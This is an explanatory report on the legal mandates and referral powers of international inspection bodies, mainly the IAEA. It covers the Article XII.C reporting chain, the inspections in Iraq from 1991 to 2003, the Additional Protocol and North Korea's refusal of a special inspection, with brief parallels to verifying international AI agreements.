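# Mandates and referral powers of international inspection bodies, and what they imply for AI

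## What an inspection mandate sets

International inspection bodies check whether states, and sometimes companies, keep safety or security rules they have accepted. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to spread civil nuclear technology and check that nobody uses it to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and stockpiles, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee aviation safety, and the European Commission sends inspectors into companies. Researchers have begun to work out what such a body could check in artificial intelligence.

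Each inspection body works under a mandate, or remit, which is the legal text that sets what it may examine, conclude, report and do. Most have a secretariat of permanent technical staff under a director-general, and a political body, a council of government representatives that decides how to act on the inspectors' work. The IAEA's political body is its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Under that definition, states judge compliance using the information inspectors give them.

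### Six choices

An inspection mandate has to specify what the rules cover, where inspectors may go, what starts an inquiry, what the body may conclude, whom it must tell, and what can happen next. The IAEA is the natural example. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) states that the agency has had more experience of rule-breaking than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

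Each state's agreement with the IAEA sets what inspections cover. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accept a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. This agreement covers all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control. India, Israel and Pakistan have an older type of agreement that applies only to particular materials or facilities.

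Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves the relevant materials. But this right covers only what is under safeguards, and only to the extent relevant to the particular project or arrangement. The state may send officials with the inspectors, provided the officials do not delay them.

Most inspections are routine, but an inquiry can also start in other ways. The IAEA's glossary lists "anomalies" that call for follow-up, such as a refusal to let inspectors in, a broken seal, or a gap in the accounts above a set quantity of material. Satellite images, public sources and intelligence from member states can also prompt questions, though the secretariat has to ask why a government is sharing its intelligence. Some treaties let one state demand an inspection of another, known as a challenge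 inspection. The IAEA can use special inspections, which go beyond routine visits and can extend to places the state never declared.

It is hard to prove that a state diverted plutonium, and much easier to conclude that inspectors cannot verify that it did not. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements allows the Board to act on the easier conclusion. A mandate that permits only the harder one gives an uncooperative state a reason to withhold information from inspectors.

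A mandate sets whom the inspectors must tell about a finding and what may follow. The IAEA's rules on this form a single chain, described in a separate section below. A mandate also has to settle who may not be told, since the IAEA must protect the confidentiality of what it learns on site.

### Three ways to be too narrow

A complaint that a mandate is too narrow can mean any of three things, and they have different remedies.

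An inspection mandate can limit inspectors to what the inspected party has declared. Specialists distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether what it contains is accurate) from its completeness (whether anything is missing). Inspectors who can test only correctness may account for all the declared material and still miss an undeclared plant, as happened with Iraq's hidden programme before 1991. The comprehensive agreements are broader. Paragraph 2 of the IAEA model gives the agency both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material, declared or not. Even so, decades into the practice, some member states have disputed the agency's authority to verify the absence of undeclared material. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes these challenges as the most disconcerting part of the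 dispute over newer inspection methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, separating checks that declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules from checks that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires an account of what known data centres are doing and some assurance that nobody has a hidden one.

The complaint can also mean that the body may act only on breaches of listed rules. The comprehensive agreements have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts material to nuclear explosives. If an inspector notices that a reactor's cooling system is close to failure but no plutonium is missing, the inspector cannot issue a finding on the cooling system under the agreement. The same inspector might be able to do so at a project that the IAEA itself assists, because the Statute includes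 health and safety measures among the things inspectors check there. Better access does not solve this problem, since the inspector has already seen the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a version of it for AI. Even if one could verify beyond doubt that a company trained a model with less than a permitted amount of computation, a separate analysis would still have to show that the threshold addresses the risk that worried people.

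Finally, the complaint can mean that nothing may happen until a political body has formally decided that a party broke the rules (a finding of non-compliance). Inspectors must then wait for a vote, even if they have seen everything and a rule plainly applies. The comprehensive agreements soften this a little, because paragraph 18 lets the Board call on a state to take "essential and urgent" action without first finding it in breach or waiting for a dispute procedure to finish.

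Negotiators can remove any one of these limits without changing the other two. For example, a body may be allowed to search a whole country but have only one rule to enforce. Even a body with many rules to enforce may depend on a council that never votes. Proposals to strengthen an inspectorate often leave unclear which limits they would remove.

### The chain in Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure for violations. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who "shall thereupon" pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct at once any non-compliance it finds. The Board must then report the matter to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for equipment and materials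 back. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, may also suspend a persistent violator from the privileges of membership by a two-thirds majority.

Those last penalties look weak because the drafters wrote the article for projects in which the IAEA would supply nuclear material and help, which is why the state in question is the "recipient State". Taking these back is a reasonable sanction against a state that misuses them, but it does much less to one that built its own enrichment plant. Governments later came to apply the article to all safeguards agreements, so real pressure has to come from the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

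The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this sequence as clear and automatic in theory, but people exercise judgement at each step.

Referral begins with the inspectors, who no longer report to the Director General. They report to the deputy who runs the Department of Safeguards, a post the Statute does not mention, and this deputy decides whether a case is credible enough to pass up. Most cases are not passed up, because with so many agreements in force, late paperwork and honest mistakes are common, and a Board that received every case would have little time for anything else. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, infers the department's criteria from past practice. By his account, it asks whether the violation made the agreement impossible to apply, whether it suggests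 that diversion has or may have occurred, and whether anything points to an intention to build weapons.

The Director General can then try to settle the matter quietly by calling in the state's ambassador, writing to a minister or flying to the capital. Findlay describes this as the secretariat's ideal, at least at the outset, because it avoids embarrassing the state if the breach was innocent, or the agency if there was no breach. It also gives a guilty state time to remove the evidence.

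When a case reaches the Board, a majority of those present and voting can decide it, provided two-thirds of members are present. Governors have usually preferred consensus, so the real threshold is often higher. They also know which countries are the accused state's allies. If the Board reports the case to the Security Council, the Council has no duty to act. It may ignore the report, issue a non-binding statement, pass a resolution demanding cooperation, or impose sanctions. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

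It is still disputed, even as a matter of law, whether the Board *must* report a finding of non-compliance to the Council. The dispute became acute in Iran's case.

The Statute also gives the IAEA a second way to bring matters to the Security Council. Under Article III.B.4, the agency must notify the Council if its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". The clause does not require a violation. Findlay suggests that it would suit a general breakdown of the safeguards system, a state leaving the treaty to build a bomb, or a case with grave suspicions but no conclusive proof. The IAEA can therefore report some dangers outside the rule its inspectors went to check, but only those that raise a question of international peace and security, which a failing cooling system probably would not.

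### Why the texts stop at the violation

Arms control agreements can run to hundreds of pages on seals, samples and inspectors' visas, but they contain almost nothing about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The nuclear texts are typical. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provision on non-compliance. The older safeguards agreements have one sentence on it, and the comprehensive ones have two paragraphs, neither of which uses the word. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up in 1997 to widen inspectors' access, adds nothing on the subject. The IAEA secretariat's glossary is little help, because it defines non-compliance as a violation of a safeguards agreement.

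Findlay's explanation starts with sovereignty. A government negotiating a detailed penalty procedure knows that others may one day use it against that government. It also worries about malicious or retaliatory accusations. Monitoring rules carry less of this risk because they apply to everyone all the time and involve no accusation. The handling of a violation also depends on alliances and other world events at the time, which drafters cannot specify in advance.

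Jenkins thinks the lack of a precise definition of non-compliance is useful. If there were one, he argues, a majority of the Board might refuse to report a dangerous case on the ground that it fell outside the wording. Discretion also lets governments give a state the benefit of the doubt, or hold back a finding while diplomats talk. The International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament took the opposite view in 2009, arguing that the IAEA should apply technical criteria and leave political consequences to the Security Council, or it would lose credibility.

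Jenkins seems right to favor leaving "non-compliance" undefined, since a list of violations drawn up in 1970 would have missed much of what came later. His argument less clearly justifies silence on procedure. A treaty can leave the term open and still require the political body to meet within thirty days of a report, or to publish its reasons for doing nothing. Jenkins himself concedes that the Board's past decisions are harder to use as precedents because it does not explain its findings.

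### Reporting and referring

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board "reports" a case to the Security Council, though journalists and diplomats commonly say it "refers" one. The IAEA's lawyers dislike "refers", and Findlay records their chagrin when even directors general used it. The word suggests that the Board hands the case over and is done with it. In fact, the Board and the Council share responsibility after the report, while inspectors continue inspecting and the Director General continues writing reports.

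"Report" can mean to give information, as in reporting the weather, or to complain to an authority, as in reporting a burglar to the police. The Board did something like both in two cases when it reported a state to the Council "for information", a category that appears in none of the legal texts.

Both verbs were still in use on 9 September 2026, when the Board voted on Iran. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, used the Statute's word, "report", while Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, used "refer" for the same vote. The Board's action was fairly modest. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), it asked the Director General to send the Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report. About fifteen months before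 the vote, in June 2025, the Board had declared Iran in non-compliance, as CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* notes.

"Referral" means passing a matter to another body that has power to act on it. The IAEA's Statute calls this "reporting", but "referral" is the handier general word for comparing inspection bodies.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the limits interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

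Suppose that parties to a treaty commit 100 breaches, 60 at declared sites and 40 at hidden ones. Inspectors may visit only declared sites, where they detect 80% of breaches, so they find 48. The political body acts on a quarter of those, or 12.

The mandate could change in one of two ways. Wider access would let inspectors also find half of the hidden breaches, adding 20 and bringing the total to 68. Alternatively, access could stay the same and the political body could act on half of the findings instead of a quarter.

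| Mandate | Breaches found | Share acted on | Breaches dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites only | 48 | one quarter | 12 |
| Wider access | 68 | one quarter | 17 |
| More willing political body | 48 | one half | 24 |
| Both changes | 68 | one half | 34 |

The number of breaches dealt with is (60*p* + 40*q*) × *a*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of declared-site and hidden breaches that inspectors find, and *a* is the share of findings on which the political body acts. The share of all breaches dealt with therefore cannot exceed *a*. If *a* is one quarter, inspectors who find every breach get 25 of them dealt with, one more than the original inspectors get when the political body acts on half of their findings.

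The example does not show that access matters less than political will. It doubles *a* but raises the number of findings by only about 40%, which favors political will in the comparison. It also counts all breaches as equal, though a party is likely to hide the worst ones. Governments that would ignore a bookkeeping fault may act on the discovery of a secret plant, in which case wider access would raise *a* too. The 100 breaches also exclude dangers that break no listed rule, so neither change would address them.

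The IAEA's record gives only a rough idea of the real values. By 2015, on Findlay's count, the secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their agreements, and the Board had found six of them in non-compliance. Six of eight is far better than a quarter, but all eight cases had already passed screening by inspectors and the Director General, and a finding does not mean that anyone fixed the problem. The secretariat was less successful at finding hidden breaches, and of the major cases up to that year, it had detected only North Korea's by itself.

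## Nuclear inspections in Iraq before and after 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement. They checked a handful of declared buildings and missed a large nuclear weapons programme. After the war, the Security Council let them go anywhere in the country and destroy the weapons-related equipment they found, and they dismantled the programme. Iraq is therefore the obvious case to cite in favour of a broad mandate, though much besides the mandate changed in 1991.

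### Counting declared material

Safeguards in the 1980s were mostly bookkeeping. A state told the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it held at each declared plant, and inspectors measured the material and compared it with the records. They also used seals and cameras to check that nobody had moved anything between visits. If the figures did not match, someone might have diverted material to a weapon, or the instruments might have been imprecise.

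In Iraq, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992).

Elsewhere on the site and around the country, Iraq was trying to make bomb fuel by several methods. Natural uranium needs enrichment, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. One method used calutrons, machines with enormous magnets that the United States had built for its wartime bomb project and later abandoned. Iraq had a calutron plant at Tarmiya and planned a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. It was also working on centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and had secretly separated six grams of plutonium. It held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to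 the IAEA, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some a by-product of making fertiliser.

Another group was designing the bomb. The programme had generous funding and aimed to build a small arsenal, but there were no indications that it had produced any nuclear weapons, according to a group of experts convened by the Security Council (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

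### Missing powers and unused ones

In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, attributes much of the failure to inspectors' limited authority. He argues that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already had the powers they gained in 1997. This seems right for Tuwaitha, where inspectors visited twice a year but had no routine right to enter the undeclared buildings.

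Tarmiya is a harder case. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, points out that the IAEA could already request a special inspection wherever it had reason to suspect nuclear work. But before the war the agency had no hard information about hidden sites. Newspapers had speculated for years, and Baute thinks a proper analysis of open sources would have shown more of Iraq's intentions. Governments held what little other information there was, and they gave inspectors edited versions of it only after the war.

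The Office of Technology Assessment describes the IAEA's implicit task as watching known plants, and says that member states had given it neither the political support nor the resources to search for secret ones. From 1985 they also froze its budget in real terms. Baute recalls a general belief that states which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their word.

The agency's own habits made things worse. Inspectors treated what they learned as confidential and kept their reports as short as possible. By Findlay's account, the secretariat brought a specific verification problem to the Board only once in its first 34 years, in 1981, when it could no longer rule out diversion at two reactors in India and Pakistan. Both governments accepted extra safeguards. Within nine months the Director General could report significant progress, so the agency might have gained from bringing problems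 to the Board more often.

Wider legal powers did not immediately change these habits. In May 1991 the first postwar team went to Iraq with the right to inspect anything. David Kay, who led the second team, later recalled that the first team's report would have stated that it had seen "everything, and they, the Iraqis, have nothing". By his account, the report gained some caveats only because three outside experts pressed for them. The IAEA never issued it, because the second team's discoveries superseded it.

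With better access, the IAEA would probably have exposed the laboratories at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. For the rest of the programme, it lacked information and encouragement more than legal authority.

### The Security Council's mandates

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the ceasefire terms in April 1991 and established the new inspection mandate. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its nuclear-weapons material, its chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It then had to accept their destruction or removal under international supervision. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the chemical, biological and missile work, while the IAEA's Director General handled nuclear matters with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM could add any location, including nuclear sites, to the sites Iraq declared, so Iraq could no longer limit inspections by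 leaving sites out of its declarations.

When Iraq obstructed the first inspection teams, the UN Security Council tightened its terms. *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded full disclosure and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment and records. In October 1991 the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring and asked for a report on them at least every six months.

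These reports went straight to the Council. Findlay explains that the Council gave the nuclear task to the Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the IAEA itself, because it hoped to keep the Board of Governors out of the case. Iraq had a seat on the Board, and US officials feared that Iraq and its supporters would disrupt decisions. The Board acted anyway, since Iraq had also broken its ordinary safeguards agreement. In July 1991 it voted 31 to 1, with Iraq opposed and three abstentions, for the first finding of non-compliance in the IAEA's history. The Board then reported the matter to the Council under Article XII.C, although the Council already knew about it.

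Blix had reported separately to the Council and the Board, using facts supplied by the same inspectors. His report to the Council listed evidence without judging whether Iraq had complied, while his report to the Board concluded that Iraq was in breach.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had the same access and reported every three months. The resolution, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, includes an unusual rule on referral. If Iraq cooperated, the Council intended to suspend most trade sanctions for 120 days at a time. If the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

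Deadlock in the Council usually protects the accused state, but under this rule it would have hurt Iraq, because any permanent member could have vetoed an attempt to keep the sanctions suspended. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until late 2002, and the Council never suspended the sanctions, so the rule was never used.

Resolution 1441, of November 2002, gave inspectors their broadest powers. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the full text. Inspectors could enter presidential sites on the same terms as any other building and halt all traffic around a place they wanted to search. They could question scientists in private, take them and their families abroad for interviews, and destroy prohibited items at their own discretion. The heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to report any interference to the Council immediately, and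 the Council had to meet as soon as it received a report.

### What the inspectors found

When the first team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991, bombs had hit every important building, and Iraqis had since stripped out the equipment, burned records and scattered debris to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need, but they left without proof of their suspicions.

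Then governments began to share intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team left. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

The second inspection team went to look for the equipment in June. Guards kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Three days later the team arrived without warning at another camp, and guards again blocked the gate. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered. On 7 July, under growing international pressure, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of uranium enrichment.

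In September the sixth team followed another intelligence tip to two buildings in central Baghdad and found the bomb designers' files, including a progress report on an implosion weapon. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the documents, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, and the inspectors refused to hand over a second set. Iraq held the team in a car park for several days while television crews broadcast the scene.

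The Council allowed 45 days for the destruction work once it approved the plans, but the nuclear part took until early 1994. By the time Amorim's panel met in 1999, inspectors had destroyed most of what they knew about in every field but still had open questions.

| Field | Destroyed, removed or accounted for | Still open in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All weapon-usable material; all known facilities and equipment for making it | Some technical documents; the extent of foreign help |
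| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles above the permitted range | Seven Iraqi-made missiles; 50 conventional warheads |
| Chemical | Over 88,000 munitions; over 600 tonnes of agent; about 4,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals | 550 mustard shells; 500 bombs; details of the nerve agent VX |
| Biological | The main production plant, Al Hakam; about 22 tonnes of growth media | Whether Iraq had disclosed the whole programme |

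Some of the chemical figures are based on quantities that Iraq declared and UNSCOM could not fully check. The panel accepted that it could not be certain, and said that how much uncertainty to tolerate was a policy judgement.

The last round of inspections was the most intense. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. By early March, the IAEA had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, told the Council on 7 March that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, though he wanted more time to finish.

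### Obstruction, spying and war

Iraq never accepted the inspections willingly. It blocked UNSCOM's first attempt to use helicopters in September 1991, and the Security Council condemned its repeated refusals of access in two 1997 resolutions, collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. In 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed to special procedures for eight presidential sites, which applied until Resolution 1441 overrode them. Later in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether.

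UNSCOM's dealings with intelligence agencies also damaged its credibility. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. But inspectors needed such agencies, whose tips had led them to the magnets and the bomb designers' files. Amorim's panel recommended that the relationship be "one-way only", with governments giving inspectors information and getting none in return. It also wanted the UN to employ more of the staff directly, instead of borrowing them free of charge from governments. Resolution 1284 then made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants. These rules reduce the risk of spying, but governments have less reason to share intelligence if they get none in return.

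UNSCOM and the IAEA also disagreed about what to report. According to Findlay, the IAEA tended to settle problems quietly, while UNSCOM reported every one it found. UNSCOM had no member states to offend and only one country to inspect, so it did not have to worry about setting precedents. When inspectors discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium, UNSCOM's deputy head, Robert Gallucci, told the Council without waiting for Blix's approval, apparently because he suspected that Blix would hesitate. Blix denied that he would have hesitated. IAEA reports grew longer and more sceptical over the following years, partly in imitation of UNSCOM's.

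Once the inspectors' conclusions affected sanctions, governments began to lobby over the wording. Under Resolution 687, the embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming in all fields. By 1997 the IAEA thought the nuclear part of this work was essentially done. The United States and Britain sent their ambassadors to tell Blix to stick to the facts and leave conclusions about compliance to the Council, while France, Russia and China wanted the agency to stop investigating the past and only monitor. The IAEA refused American requests to keep more issues open and also refused to give up its right to investigate. Blix suggested informally to Council members that they could declare the nuclear goals met, but they did not.

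In December 1998 the United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq for refusing to cooperate. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December. The IAEA left the same day because it depended on UNSCOM's logistics, according to an IAEA report republished by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Iraq then refused to let either body back for almost four years.

Iraq still admitted an IAEA team, however, to check sealed stocks of uranium under the ordinary safeguards agreement. The IAEA warned that these visits were no substitute for the inspections the Council had ordered. Visits under this narrow mandate continued despite the breakdown that had stopped the Council's broader inspections, presumably because the visits required so little of Iraq.

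When inspectors returned, their findings did not prevent a war. The day the Council adopted Resolution 1441, China and Russia stressed that only UNMOVIC and the IAEA had authority to report violations. The United States replied that the text did not stop member states from defending themselves or enforcing UN resolutions. Neither inspectorate ever reported a "material breach", the resolution's term for a serious violation. The inspectors withdrew in March 2003, ahead of the US-led invasion.

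### Breadth, defeat and sanctions

The same agency that found almost nothing in Iraq in the 1980s uncovered almost all of the country's nuclear program in the 1990s. Supporters of broad mandates can cite this contrast, but by then Iraq had also lost a war, was under a trade embargo and faced the threat of more bombing, and foreign governments had started to pass on intelligence. Comparing the two periods doesn't show which of these changes, including the broader mandate, mattered.

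The years after 1991 are more informative, because the inspectors' legal rights changed little while their results changed a lot. The team of May 1991 could go anywhere but proved nothing. A month later, another team with the same rights also had reconnaissance photographs, and it caught the convoy. Broad access therefore achieved little in the first weeks without information about where to look, though the photographs would have been much less useful to inspectors who could visit only declared buildings.

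In August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country. To pre-empt what he might reveal, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents and let inspectors interview its staff. Until that year, Iraq had concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme, even though inspectors had had nearly unlimited rights of access for four years.

Defeat and sanctions do not explain the results on their own either. Coercion got inspectors into the country, but they still had to find the equipment themselves. Both defeat and sanctions were in place in April 1991, when Iraq declared that it had no nuclear-weapons material, and that summer, when it was driving its magnets from camp to camp.

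The gap in inspections from 1998 to 2002 is the best evidence for the rival explanation. Sanctions continued during the gap, and the IAEA later found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The embargo and the destruction in earlier years may have been enough to contain Iraq. Baute thinks the inspections had also been a strong deterrent, and *UN Inspections in Iraq*, a progress report from the last round, made the same argument. Neither can show what Iraq would have done without inspections.

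Governments lost a lot during the gap by having nobody on the ground. Officials could not tell from satellite images and defectors' stories whether a suspicious building mattered, and they tended to assume the worst. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which the CIA published in October 2002, claimed that most elements of Iraq's biological weapons effort were "larger and more advanced than they were before the Gulf war". After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons of mass destruction and found no such programme. The inspectors had been cautious in their claims and were much closer to the truth.

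ElBaradei credited "a combination of sanctions and inspections", which fits the record better than either explanation alone. Iraq let inspectors in because it had lost a war and wanted the embargo lifted, and the inspectors' broad rights then let them act on intelligence. The case supports broad access as a way of finding things out, but gives much less support to the idea that an undefeated government would ever agree to it.

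### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA sought some of the same access in other countries that it had in Iraq after 1991 through the Additional Protocol of 1997. States can add the protocol to their existing safeguards agreements.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, research related to producing nuclear fuel, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit any place on such a site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. Inspectors had learned in Iraq to take such samples by wiping surfaces and analysing the particles, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone.

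Baute argues that these rights would have opened the rest of Tuwaitha to inspection in the 1980s. They are weaker for an undeclared plant like Tarmiya, because a state that cannot give access to such a location may instead offer samples from nearby or some other means of answering the inspectors' question. The protocol also gives inspectors no power to destroy equipment or take scientists abroad for interviews.

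The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary because the agency's right to enter a country comes from an agreement with that country. A government that signed a safeguards agreement in the 1970s can reasonably say that it never agreed to give up more sovereignty than that agreement required. The Office of Technology Assessment called this the most fundamental limit on the IAEA's ability to detect weapons programmes. Refusing the protocol may look suspicious, but it breaks no rule, so the states that other governments most want inspected are free to stay out.

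The Security Council ended the special inspection mandate in June 2007 without declaring Iraq back in compliance, and there was no agreed procedure for closing the case. In March 2010, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano wrote to the Council that Iraq was cooperating well and had agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions that December, almost twenty years after the 1991 ceasefire.

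## Undeclared nuclear sites in North Korea and Syria

The IAEA can demand access to an undeclared site even in a state that has never accepted the Additional Protocol, because the state's ordinary safeguards agreement allows for special inspections. The IAEA demanded one in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. When Syria was suspected of building a secret reactor, IAEA officials argued for years over whether to request a special inspection and never did. In both cases the Board of Governors found the state in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which did very little.

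### Paragraphs 73 and 77

Paragraphs 73 and 77 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, set out the rules on special inspections. North Korea's agreement repeats these rules in Articles 73 and 77, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints the text.

Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection on two grounds. The IAEA may want to check a special report that the state has sent in, or it may consider that what it has learned from the state's explanations and from routine inspections "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The second ground is easy to meet, since the agency doesn't need evidence of a weapons programme. A special inspection can cover undeclared places and records that routine inspectors aren't allowed to see.

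The secretariat requests a special inspection and does not need the Board's approval first. Other states can only lobby for one, whereas they have the right to demand a challenge inspection.

Paragraph 77 weakens this considerably. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, they can use the agreement's dispute procedures or, more quickly, the Board can call for "essential and urgent" action under paragraph 18. A state that still refuses has broken its agreement, and the Board can report it to the Security Council, but inspectors have no power to force their way in.

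In February 1992, partly with North Korea in mind, the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and said it expected them to be rare. The first took place within months, after Romania's new government asked for one "without delay". It had discovered that officials under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without telling the IAEA. Inspectors confirmed this in May. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser to Director General Hans Blix, later wrote that the new rulers simply wanted to discredit Ceaușescu.

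Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counts only two attempts at a special inspection, in Romania and North Korea. Findlay cites an agency lawyer's recollection of three more before 1991, all at declared sites. On either count, the IAEA had not used this power at an undeclared site in an unwilling state before 1993.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material and plants.

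The declaration included a nearly finished building at Yongbyon that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from the waste. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small experimental reactor. When Blix visited in May, officials told him their only earlier experience was an experiment in the 1970s that yielded a few grams. They had supposedly then built a large plant without building a pilot plant first.

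Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in each depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match, but these did not. The mismatch implied that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, as well as waste the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing. Blix told the Security Council, in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published, that the samples were "like two gloves which don't match", so there should be two more gloves somewhere. He could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

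The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures, producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

American satellite photographs showed two suspect sites at Yongbyon. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited briefly in September 1992. They saw only one storey, which held military equipment, but photographs taken during the building's construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. The other was an outdoor site laid out much like the waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In autumn 1992 the North Koreans covered it with earth, removed the road to it, and planted trees and shrubs on top.

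### Request and refusal

Late in 1992, Blix first asked for a "visit" instead of a formal special inspection, because he thought it would be less dramatic. He relied on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site, declared or not. North Korea answered that the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a third party. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in conventional military work, but that a state could not exempt a site from inspection by calling it military.

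On 9 February 1993, after another inspection team had spent nearly two weeks in Yongbyon without getting a satisfactory explanation, Blix formally requested access to the sites under paragraph 73. North Korea sent its minister to Vienna for talks but did not open them.

The Board viewed the satellite photographs in closed session on 22 February. According to Findlay, agency officials had never before shown the Board American intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed directing North Korea to accept a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. The resolution called the access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

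North Korea replied that it was in a "state of semi-war" because of an American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect.

On 1 April 1993 the Board voted 28 to 2 against North Korea, with China and Libya opposed and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. It made two findings:

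- North Korea was in non-compliance, because it had refused access that its agreement required.
- Under paragraph 19, the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons.

Before using paragraph 19, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The paragraph suited the North Korean case because nobody outside the country knew how much plutonium was missing. North Korea kept the inspectors out, which prevented them from proving diversion but gave the Board grounds for both findings.

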